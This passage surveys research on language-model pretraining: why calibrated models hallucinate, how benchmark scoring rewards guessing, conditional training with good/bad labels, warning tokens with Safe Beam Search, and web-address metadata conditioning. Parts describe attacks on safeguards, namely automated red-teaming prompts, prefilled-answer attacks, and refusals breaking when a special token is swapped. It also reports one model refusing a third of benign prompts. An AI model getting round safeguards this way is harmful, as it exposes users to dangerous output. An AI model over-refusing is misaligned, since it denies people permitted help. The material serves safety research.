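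A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala's similar condition for a language model is that the statements it generates with a given probability should, taken together, be about as common in real text as in the model's output. If 20% of real birthday statements concern people missing from the corpus, then about 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must be ones absent from the corpus.

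The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones (ignoring leap years), so almost all of that 20% will be false.

Kalai and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, they proved that with a probability of at least 99%

$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

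Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by $N$. $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The error rate assumes that people ask each question as often as it appears in the training data, so questions about famous people count for more.

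Suppose a corpus has 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern people who appear only once. The singleton rate is then 0.20. Subtracting the second term (2/364, or about 0.005) and the third (about 0.015) gives 0.18, so a perfectly calibrated model would get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. With only 1 million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term would be 0.118 and the lower bound would fall to about 8%. A companion result shows that the 18% bound is close to the best possible, since with 100 million statements some calibrated model would have an error rate of at most about 20.1%.

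In the theorem, the people who appear once serve only to estimate how many people never appear, and the bound holds even if the model remembers every birthday it has seen. Real models don't remember them all, because one exposure leaves a weak trace that later training can erase, as in the single-passage experiments. A real model's error rate could therefore well be higher than the bound. Models are much less likely to get a fact wrong if it appears many times, and Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

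### Tests and objections

The theory depends on models being calibrated, and pretraining gives some reason to expect this. If a model gave too much total probability to its high-probability answers, lowering all those probabilities by the same factor would reduce its loss, so successful training should remove the excess. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. Multiple-choice questions are a weaker test than the theory requires, because the model chooses among four options instead of generating statements.

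Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on records of films with their actors, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Calibration got worse at the same time, which may be why the share of false records rose only about half as much.

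They also made calibration worse on purpose by training T5-small, an older Google model, on invented biographies and repeating 5% of the examples ten times each in the last part of training. The rate of false statements fell by about 40%, apparently because the model became overconfident about the repeated examples and produced fewer uncertain statements. The effect depends heavily on the model. In two versions of GPT-2, repetition helped only at the start of training, reducing false statements by 8% to 10%, and late repetition increased them. Repetition may also make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

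Kalai and Vempala argue that many facts can appear only once even in a corpus that covers much of the web, because developers deliberately remove duplicates and the web contains many documents, such as minutes of public meetings, whose details nobody repeats. In many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear only once stays constant as the collection grows.

The theory also does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Judges have fined lawyers for citing court cases that a chatbot made up, and models often invent academic references. But most publications appear in several places, such as indexes and authors' websites, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic and other things that follow rules. *Evaluating large language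 models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes unavoidable errors to one-off details rather than to regular, repeated patterns such as grammar.

Some errors come from the design of the model rather than gaps in the corpus. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", it answered either 2 or 3. The model reads tokens, which can hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

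Kalai and colleagues point out that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, although many commentators have concluded that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of questions, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never invent anything. But it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text, since real documents are full of facts missing from its database. Their theorem applies to base models that predict text well, and later training can move a model away from that aim.

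Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will very probably give some to false ones, whether or not it is well calibrated. Collecting more data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the corpus. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but wrong for answers that follow from two known facts, so the proof does not rule out a model that reliably goes beyond its documents. The proof also uses an unusual definition of a fact, which includes any statement that the source of the documents could produce. If that source is a forum full of myths, a model that repeats the myths is not hallucinating under this definition.

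A model that only repeated its documents would invent nothing, but it would be of limited use. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) studies this conflict mathematically, treating a language as a set of valid strings. For many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover all the valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) adds that permitting a higher error rate makes it possible to generate collections of languages that can't be generated at a lower rate.

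Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training partly because of how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday improves the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so a model less than 90% sure would do better to say it didn't know.

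## Labels that mark text as good or bad

A model usually has to infer from the wording of a prompt what kind of text should follow. Developers can give it a clearer clue by labeling the training data. In conditional training, they put a control token meaning something like "good" or "bad" before each piece of text and train the model on all of it. They then start every output with the "good" token. The model still learns from the bad text, but mostly as text that follows the "bad" token.

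The best-known early example is CTRL (2019), which put control tokens at the start of whole documents. Korbak and colleagues applied the method to human preferences and found that labeling each sentence, or each line of code, worked much better than labeling whole documents. Labels can also name a document's source, such as its web address, without judging the text.

### How conditional training works

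The procedure has four steps:

1. A scoring program rates every sentence in the corpus. For offensive language, this can be a classifier that estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic.
2. Sentences on the right side of a chosen threshold get the token "good" in front of them, and the others get "bad".
3. The model trains on the labelled corpus in the usual way, by predicting every token, including the labels.
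4. To generate text, the software starts with "good" and sets the probability of "bad" to zero, so that the model cannot switch labels partway through.

Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences without a label, which slightly improved the model's general ability at almost no cost.

The obvious alternative is filtering, which removes bad documents before training. Let $y_1$ to $y_n$ be the sentences of a document and $c_1$ to $c_n$ their labels. The losses for that document under ordinary training, filtering and conditional training are then

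$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = -\log p_\theta(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n)$$

$$L_{\text{filtering}} = \begin{cases} -\log p_\theta(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_n) & \text{if the average score is above } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$L_{\text{conditional}} = -\log p_\theta(c_1, y_1, c_2, y_2, \dots, c_n, y_n)$$

where $t$ is the threshold. A document whose loss is always zero has no effect on the weights, so filtering is the same as leaving it out. Conditional training leaves nothing out and changes only the text that comes before each sentence.

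Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 sentences in a corpus are offensive. The classifier labels 45 of them "bad" and misses five, and it also labels 20 harmless sentences "bad" by mistake. A model that matches the frequencies in its corpus would then produce offensive sentences at these rates:

| Training | Sentences the output imitates | Offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | all 1,000 | 5% |
| Filtering | the 935 that passed | 0.5% |
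| Conditional, after "good" | the 935 labelled "good" | 0.5% |
| Conditional, after "bad" | the 65 labelled "bad" | 69% |

The label changes the odds by Bayes' rule, as a chatty style did in the forum example. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes alignment in general the same way, with the pretrained model supplying the starting probabilities and evidence about what people want updating them.

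In this example, filtering and labelling give equally clean outputs, and the classifier's five misses affect both equally. The case for labelling therefore depends on what a model gains from the other 65 sentences. They may contain useful facts and vocabulary, and they show the model what offensive text looks like.

### Tests on small models

Korbak and colleagues compared the methods in 2023 on models with 124 million parameters, each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Olmo 3 trained on more than a thousand times as much text, so the scale of these experiments is mainly of historical interest. The comparison covered three tasks: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing code that follows PEP8, Python's style guide.

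The researchers generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. The average score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. The same classifier had labelled the training text, which biases the test in favour of any method that uses its scores. If the classifier wrongly accepts some kind of insult, it labels that insult "good" in training and scores it as clean in the test.

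Filtering produced the cleanest code and came first or second on all three tasks. It also gave better results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the filtered model was the only one trained with feedback that matched the ordinary model.

However, filtering seemed to make models lose more general ability on the personal-information and code tasks. This was measured by how far a model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3, or of a related OpenAI model for code. The measure is rough, and for code its results conflict with those of HumanEval, which tests whether programs work. Filtering also left fewer documents, so they had to be repeated several times to keep the amount of training equal.

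On a set of language-understanding tests, the differences were small. After further training on each test, the models from the toxicity task averaged 72.1 with ordinary pretraining, 71.4 with labels and 71.0 with filtering.

The researchers also had another language model write prompts designed to draw out bad text. They did this over ten rounds, using the most effective prompts from each round as examples for the next. On toxicity and personal information, the models trained with labels did up to ten times better on average than the ordinary ones, but their scores were still getting worse after the tenth round.

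The results are less favourable for the worst single prompts. The most effective toxicity prompt produced an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the labelled one. For personal information, the labelled model did worse, producing 58 detected items per 1,000 characters compared with about 36 from the ordinary model. The prompt that produced the 58 items was a list of email addresses. Such a list is strong evidence that more addresses will follow, and a single "good" label at the start apparently did not outweigh it.

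### Labelling from the start or afterwards

Most developers teach preferences after pretraining, so Korbak and colleagues also tested adding labels late in training. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used labelled text for the rest. The model labelled from the start produced 1.3 detected items of personal information per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 with labels only in the last half of training and 2.3 with labels only in the last tenth. It also took ten rounds of attacks to bring the model labelled from the start to a score that a late-labelled model reached after one.

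Part of this gap may be a side effect of changing a trained model's vocabulary. Adding the two new tokens made the models worse for about the first 100 million tokens of training, nearly a third of the shorter run. But even that run was long compared with common practice. Korbak and colleagues cite other projects in which later training made up 0.1% to 1.6% of the total.

### A warning token in unsafe text

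In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on a corpus in which only the unsafe passages were marked. They used classifiers to rate the text for danger from 0 to 5, then inserted a warning token at a random 5% of the positions in passages rated unsafe.

Because the warning token appears in the middle of unsafe text, the model learns to predict it there. A procedure called Safe Beam Search therefore uses the token's probability as a danger signal while the model is writing. It keeps several partial answers at once and extends each with likely next tokens. It then checks how likely the warning token is to come next in each extended answer and discards the half where it is most likely. From the remaining half, it keeps the answers that are most likely according to the model.

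For example, if four candidates have warning probabilities of 1%, 2%, 9% and 30%, the procedure discards the last two. Because it only compares candidates with each other, it discards half of them even when all are harmless and keeps half even when all are dangerous.

The warning token was one part of a larger package. Maini and colleagues also rewrote unsafe documents to explain their dangers, turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses, and added texts on moral questions. After pretraining, the models received safety training and then further training on school mathematics, which is harmless in itself but tends to weaken refusals. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded afterwards:

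| Pretraining corpus | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral texts | 20.0% |
| Full package, with warning token and search | 8.4% |

Most of the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% came before the warning token was added. The token and the search account for the last 11.6 percentage points, although their effect might have been different without the other changes.

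Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the warning token only after pretraining. About 30% of attacks succeeded against that model, compared with about 8% when the token was there from the start. This agrees with the earlier result on late labels, but the two models may have differed in more than timing. The paper describes the late-token model as having standard pretraining, so it may also have lacked the rewritten documents and refusals.

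### When to begin

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the same package of safety interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. Each model read only safe text until then. A fourth model, which they list as 100%, read only safe text throughout.

The best starting point depended on how the software chose the output. Ordinary sampling here meant drawing from the ten most probable next tokens.

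| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat the model | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four. In the previous experiment, too, training on only the safest text made attacks more successful. One explanation is that a model trained without examples of harmful text cannot detect that a harmful request is unusual, so it continues the request like any other prompt. If so, including toxic text in the training data may improve safety even without labels.

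The search depends on a reliable link between the warning token and dangerous text, so more training with the token would plausibly help. Sam and colleagues found some support for this inside the models, where a linear probe separated safe from unsafe text most accurately when the warning tokens had been present from the start of training. This explanation does not account for the optimised prompts, which are an exception.

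The experiment did not hold the total amount of safety text constant, so an earlier start also meant more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently make the models safer, so the amount alone cannot explain the results under ordinary sampling. It could still explain part of the advantage that an early start gave the search.

The safe-only model also scored lower on factual knowledge. It correctly answered 6.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia test, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the whole package from the start. This may be because the rewritten documents kept many of the facts in the unsafe originals, though Sam and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the rewritten text. Across seven tests of general ability, the average gap between the two models was only about one percentage point.

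### Errors in the labels

All these methods rely on a program to label text as bad. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used the classifier that Maini and colleagues had released. They had Claude Opus 4.6 re-rate a sample of 975 documents that the classifier had placed in its most severe category. Claude agreed in only 2.7% of cases and rated 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, chemical safety sheets and source code.

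Claude's ratings are imperfect too, but their errors probably don't account for all of such a large disagreement. It partly reflects a choice by Maini and colleagues, who used the higher of two classifiers' scores because they preferred false alarms to missed dangers.

False alarms do limited damage to text that follows "good". If the classifier wrongly flagged 300 harmless sentences in the invented corpus above, instead of 20, the share of offensive sentences after "good" would rise only from 0.5% to 0.8%. Filtering would lose all 300, while conditional training would keep them under the wrong label. False alarms could do more damage to Safe Beam Search, because a model that has often seen the warning token in source code may predict it there again.

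Missed cases matter more because the model then learns bad text as an example of good text. Minder and colleagues checked only documents that the classifier had flagged, so their check gives no estimate of how many bad documents it missed.

A model trained on too many warnings might refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. On two other tests, Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of benign prompts, about twice the rate of their own models. When they applied their own post-training to SafeLM's base model, refusals fell to 17.3%, though attacks succeeded more often. SafeLM's post-training, rather than the warning token, therefore probably caused most of the excess refusals.

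### Harmful answers from harmless text

Even a perfect classifier would not prevent every harmful answer, because a model can produce one by combining harmless statements. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an artificial corpus about imaginary drugs and their effects. They treated a statement that a drug causes heart failure as safe, since a patient might need to know it, but treated answering the question "Which drug would cause heart failure?" as unsafe.

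Removing every unsafe statement from the training data did not stop the models from giving harmful answers. After safety training, they refused direct requests, but when the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer, the models gave a harmful answer in 30.6% of cases. This rose to 43.2% after further training on harmless material. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

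Li and colleagues instead put a label after each stretch of text, stating whether that text was safe. An "unsafe" label came with a token that ends the text, so a model that labels its own answer unsafe will tend to stop. With this method, the two attack rates were 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy was 75.0%. The results differ from those of conditional training because there the label comes first, so the model does not label what it has already written.

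They also tested the method on real web text, training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The model resisted attacks through the prompt better than an ordinarily pretrained model and SafeLM did. But the post-training examples contained the same labels, so the improvement cannot be credited to pretraining alone.

### The bad text remains available

Conditional training makes bad text unlikely after the label "good" and easy to produce after "bad". In the invented example, 69% of the text after "bad" is offensive, compared with 5% for a model trained without labels. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block the "bad" token, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can still use it.

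*Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models* (Rallio, 2023), a note published by the open-source AI organisation LAION, gives a harmless example. It describes models trained on documents with descriptive tags. Changing the tags was enough to turn the same model from a helpful chatbot into a very unhelpful one.

Good behaviour can also depend on a token being present. Minder and colleagues trained their assistants with a special token before each answer. When they replaced it with the word "assistant", refusals broke down in all their models, including those with ordinary pretraining.

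Filtering is the better tool when a model should not know something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens, which harmed other abilities less than removing whole documents. For their largest models, this had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute 7,000-fold. They also found that filtering can work despite errors in the labels if there is enough pretraining. The argument for keeping the text is stronger for an aim such as politeness, because the model should know what an insult is without using one.

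### Larger models

Google used control tokens in PaLM 2, a leading model of 2023. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google added them to only a fraction of the pretraining data, and the results on toxicity were good. Rallio tried descriptive tags, but only in further training of existing models with 3, 7 and 20 billion parameters, and published example outputs without measurements.

The experiments from 2025 and 2026 are larger than those of 2023, but still far below the size of current commercial models. Minder and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens. They added short comments to about 10% of the documents, rather than good and bad labels. Each comment follows a special token, and in it an imagined assistant reflects on the text in light of a list of principles.

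Starting these comments at the beginning of pretraining, instead of near the end, improved the models' choices in moral dilemmas by about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and by 19 at 3 billion. The larger model also had five times as much training text, so it is hard to tell whether its greater improvement came from its size or from the extra text. Adding the comments near the end protected models of both sizes against attacks as well as starting them at the beginning, or slightly better. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet known whether the benefits continue in much larger models.

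The evidence on filtering at larger scales differs with the filter's purpose. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters meant to improve general performance. It reports that models trained on unfiltered web text eventually overtake those trained on filtered text as model size and training increase, which suggests that discarding text hurts performance more when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. Rathi and Radford measured how thoroughly filtering removes a chosen kind of knowledge, and found that it becomes more effective as models grow. A large model could benefit from most of the text that a quality filter rejects and still fail to learn medicine from a corpus that contains no medical text.

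## Labels that name the source

Labelling text as good or bad requires a program to judge it, and such programs make mistakes. Labelling text with its web address requires no such judgment, because the software that collects web pages records every page's address, though developers usually discard it before training. A reader can often tell from the website's name, before reading the text, whether a page about Tim Cook, the head of Apple, is a biography or a string of jokes about his surname.

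Metadata conditioning means training a model on documents together with information about them. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training. They left out the labels for the last 10%, which they call the cooldown, so that the model would also work on ordinary prompts.

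The loss counts only the document's own tokens. If $m$ is the label and $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the tokens of the document, the losses in the two stages are

$$L_{\text{labelled}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid m, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \qquad L_{\text{cooldown}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

So the model learns to use the label but not to predict it, whereas models trained with "good" and "bad" tokens learned to do both. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that also training the model to predict the label slightly lowered test scores.

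The main comparison used models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens of web text. On ten tests of knowledge and common sense, with no web address in the prompts, the model trained with source labels averaged 56.7 and an ordinary one averaged 55.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the labelled model matched it with 33% less data.

The one-point gain was small and uneven. The score on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, rose by 5.2 points, while the scores on three other tests fell. The researchers trained each model only once. To estimate the effect of chance, they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run with different data and got averages between 55.5 and 55.7. This range probably understates the variation, since all three runs shared the first 90% of training. Still, the labelled model scored higher at all four sizes, from 600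 million to 8 billion parameters, and on all three corpora, with gains of 0.2 to 1.1 points.

The labelled model was slightly worse at predicting new text, so the average loss did not measure whatever the labels improved.

### Steering by web address

A user can also put a web address before a prompt. Gao and colleagues did this with the 1.6-billion-parameter model, using questions with no worked examples. One address belonged to 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, and the other to Fact Monster, a trivia site.

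| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Changing only the address changed the CommonsenseQA score by 7.3 points. Most of that difference came from the trivia site's address, which raised the score, while the forum's address lowered it by only about one point.

Invented addresses work too. The researchers made up a suitable website for each type of test, such as "factquizmaster" for the elementary science questions, and did not try alternatives. These addresses raised the labelled model's average across ten tests from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's average barely changed. Presumably no training document came from a site called "factquizmaster", so the model had no source by that name to imitate. But it processes an address as a series of tokens, and its training data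 included many real addresses containing words like "fact" and "quiz".

The models wrote less toxic text when given Wikipedia's web address. This was true even of the ordinary model, which was trained without labels, though its training documents would have contained many web addresses. Toxicity fell more in the model trained with labels.

Sometimes a label must indicate which of several answers is right for a place. The answer to "Which agency releases census numbers?" depends on the country, and a model that has learned several answers may give the most common one everywhere. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, trained models on news articles, with or without a label giving the web address, country and continent. They asked the models 1,700 questions of this kind, each under the labels of two countries, and counted how often a model's preference switched to the right answer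 for each country.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Both models had the labels in their prompts during this test, so the ordinary model also had the country's name in its prompt, and this accounts for most of the switching. Training with labels added 1.7 points at the smaller size and 2.8 at the larger, much less than increasing the model's size did. Even the best model did not switch on three quarters of the questions.

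Mukherjee and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted news from each continent. The web address alone gave nearly all the benefit of the full label, perhaps because many addresses contain a country code or the name of a local newspaper. When the researchers left a continent out of the corpus, predictions for that continent got worse with or without labels, because a label can only direct a model to what it has learned from the corpus.

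### Exaggerating a label

Software can make a label's effect stronger than it was in training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, computed the raw score of each possible next token twice, once with the label and once without, and extended the difference:

$$u = u_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(u_{\text{label}} - u_{\text{none}})$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, at $\gamma = 1$ it has its normal effect, and values above 1 exaggerate that effect. Suppose a word about politics has a probability of 20% without a fashion label and 10% with it, while a word about clothes goes from 1% to 4%. The politics word is 20 times as likely as the clothes word without the label and 2.5 times as likely with it. At $\gamma = 2$, the clothes word becomes 3.2 times as likely as the politics word.

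Fan and colleagues prompted one of their models with the words "Julius Caesar was assassinated because" and a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty. With $\gamma = 0$, the model wrote that Caesar was trying to become king. With $\gamma = 1$, it wrote that the assassins feared for their own power, then went on to discuss Roman clothing. With $\gamma = 2$, the reason was Caesar's taste in makeup, and with $\gamma = 4$, it was too much jewellery. Probably no document in the corpus gives either of the last two reasons, which the model produced by combining the subject of the prompt with that of the label.

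Labels had a similar effect on the model's completions of another prompt, "Paris is known for". When the label was the address of a medical news site, the model praised the city's medical history but wrongly credited it with the discovery of insulin, which took place in Toronto.

The researchers had a model trained with labels continue 50 health prompts, then asked GPT-4o to rate the continuations out of 10. The average was 8.01 without a label, 8.26 with a label for health articles, and 9.07 when they exaggerated that label. A model trained without labels scored 7.66 with the same exaggerated label. On history prompts with an exaggerated quality label, however, the model trained without labels scored higher, at 7.04 compared with 6.45.

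### Grouping documents together

The steering experiments use the meaning of a website's name. To see whether the meaning also matters for learning, Gao and colleagues replaced each name with a random string. Documents from the same site still shared a label, but the label no longer contained words such as "wiki" or "news".

| Label during training | Average on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
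| Website name | 56.7 |
| Random string for each website | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

The random strings worked just as well as the real names, so the main benefit in training seems to come from grouping documents that belong together. The groups need to be fairly small, since the ending "org" covers a wide variety of sites and gave only half the gain. The result for topics shows that the groups don't have to be websites. Rare sites contribute too. When the researchers kept only the names of the most common sites and marked the rest as unknown, the average was 56.3 or 56.4, depending on how many names they kept.

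A model trained on random strings would presumably not respond to an invented address like "factquizmaster", because it could not infer what the name means. So the same label can have two uses, only one of which depends on its wording.

Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why grouping helps a model that will later have no labels. The model may learn which groups are worth learning from, or the labels may help it organise what it learns, whatever the quality of each group. The researchers did not test either explanation directly.

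An earlier experiment supports the first. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on short biographies of invented people that gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They used the models' accuracy to calculate how much knowledge each model had stored per parameter. They then added junk data, which made up seven eighths of the training tokens. The junk was also biographies, but of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so each person appeared less than once on average and the model could learn almost nothing about them.

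This table compares the knowledge stored from the useful biographies with what a model stored after seeing each one 100 times with no junk.

| Training | Times the model saw each useful fact | Knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 100% |
| Junk | 100 | about 5% |
| Junk | 300 | about 33% |
| Junk | 1,000 | about 77% |
| Junk, with useful text marked | 100 | about 50% |
| Junk, with useful text marked | 300 | about 100% |

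In the second row, the model was trained on the useful facts as many times as in the first, but stored only a twentieth as much. Adding the same special token before every useful biography cut the loss from 20-fold to two-fold. With 300 exposures, the model trained on the marked text stored as much as one trained without junk.

Nothing in the training indicated that the marker meant "useful". Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model can learn on its own which sources are rich in knowledge and prioritize them. They suggest that putting a domain name before each web page would have the same effect. The later result with random strings is consistent with this, since the marker also had no meaning of its own.

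Junk that described only 1,000 people, repeatedly, did no harm. The damage came from the many details that the model could not learn, rather than from the amount of other text. The web has plenty of both kinds of junk, and few websites consist entirely of useful facts or entirely of junk, so labels will probably help less on an ordinary corpus. Gao and colleagues' one-point gain is consistent with that, although their tests measured something different.

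### When the label is missing

A model trained only on labelled documents can do badly on a prompt without a label. Gao and colleagues trained one such model without the cooldown and tested it with no address in the prompt. It averaged 50.3, more than five points below the ordinarily trained model. On CommonsenseQA it scored 37.2, compared with 64.8 for the ordinary model.

The cooldown raised the average to 56.7 using only a tenth of the training tokens. The model probably already had most of the common-sense knowledge but could not use it without a label, since it seems unlikely to have learned so much in that last tenth. Mixing the unlabelled documents in throughout training worked nearly as well, with an average of 56.4. Extending the cooldown from 10% to 20% of training made no real difference, and at 30% the average fell slightly.

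Including some unlabelled text does not always solve the problem. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) removed the labels from half of their training examples and still found a large failure on short prompts.

The researchers used artificial languages to control exactly what information the labels contained. A program built each string of symbols in five steps, using one of two sets of rules at each step, which gives $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. A full label listed all five choices, while a partial label listed the first one or the first three. They then gave the trained models the beginning of a string, without a label, and checked whether the completed string was grammatical, meaning that it followed the combined rules of all the grammars.

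| Choices labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

With a five-token prompt, the model trained without labels completed 81% of strings correctly, and the model trained with full labels completed none correctly. The harm on short prompts depended heavily on how detailed the labels were, and labelling a single choice did almost no damage. By 25 tokens, the gap between those two models had closed, and the models with partial labels were slightly ahead of the one without labels, so labels could help as well as harm.

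Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the mixture formula. Labels in training make it easier to learn what each source would write next. But because the label identifies the source, training does little to teach the model to work out the source posterior from the text. A long prompt makes the source obvious even without a label, and the model can then use what it learned about each source.

In the forum example, a chatty prompt raised the probability of the answer Y from 15% to 56% because it made a forum post more likely. A model that has learned exactly how often each source gives Y, but doesn't use the chatty style to infer the source, would still give Y a probability of only 15%. Adding a label that names the forum would raise that model's probability to 75%, which is Y's share among forum posts.

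The researchers looked for this weakness by training probes to identify the rule choices. After five tokens, the probes did no better than chance on models trained with three or five labelled choices, but they could often identify the grammar in a model trained without labels. After 50 or 100 tokens, most of that difference had disappeared.

One result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. Without a label in the prompt, all the models had almost exactly the same average loss, even at individual positions in the string. At the sixth token, for instance, it was 0.8867 for the model without labels and 0.8866 for the one with full labels. Higuchi and colleagues suggest that better knowledge of each source offsets worse inference of the source, but it would be surprising if the two effects cancelled so precisely at every position. A single wrong token makes a whole string ungrammatical,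 so small differences in the predictions can add up, but that alone hardly seems enough to explain a fall from 81% to zero.

Tests on real text show the same pattern, but much more weakly. Fan and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. For the labelled model, 90% of the documents included their web addresses throughout training. When the prompt contained five worked examples, the labelled model averaged 47.8 on nine tests and the ordinary model 46.7. With no examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7, so the labelled model lost most of its advantage but did not fall behind. Gao and colleagues also used five examples in their main tests, which may have shown their method at its best.

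### Which labels speed up training

Fan and colleagues also tested a score for educational quality and a label giving the page's topic and format, chosen from 24 topics and 24 formats. Only web addresses clearly improved training. With them, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Adding a quality score to the address lowered the average to 46.1, below that of ordinary training.

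This seemed to conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, whose topic labels had worked about as well as website names. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, offers an explanation. They kept the same type of model and corpus but made the labels more detailed. The original quality score had just three values, because it was a whole number and the corpus included only pages rated 3 or higher. The new score had two digits. For topics, another language model wrote a short description of each page, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiment, instead of choosing from a fixed list.

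| Label before the text | Average on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality, three values | 46.6 |
| Quality, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Five tokens with no meaning | 47.1 |

Only the detailed labels helped. A model trained on 60 billion tokens with the two-digit quality score matched one trained the ordinary way on 100 billion, as did a model trained with the web address. So the first paper's conclusion about quality and topic labels applies only to the coarse versions it tested.

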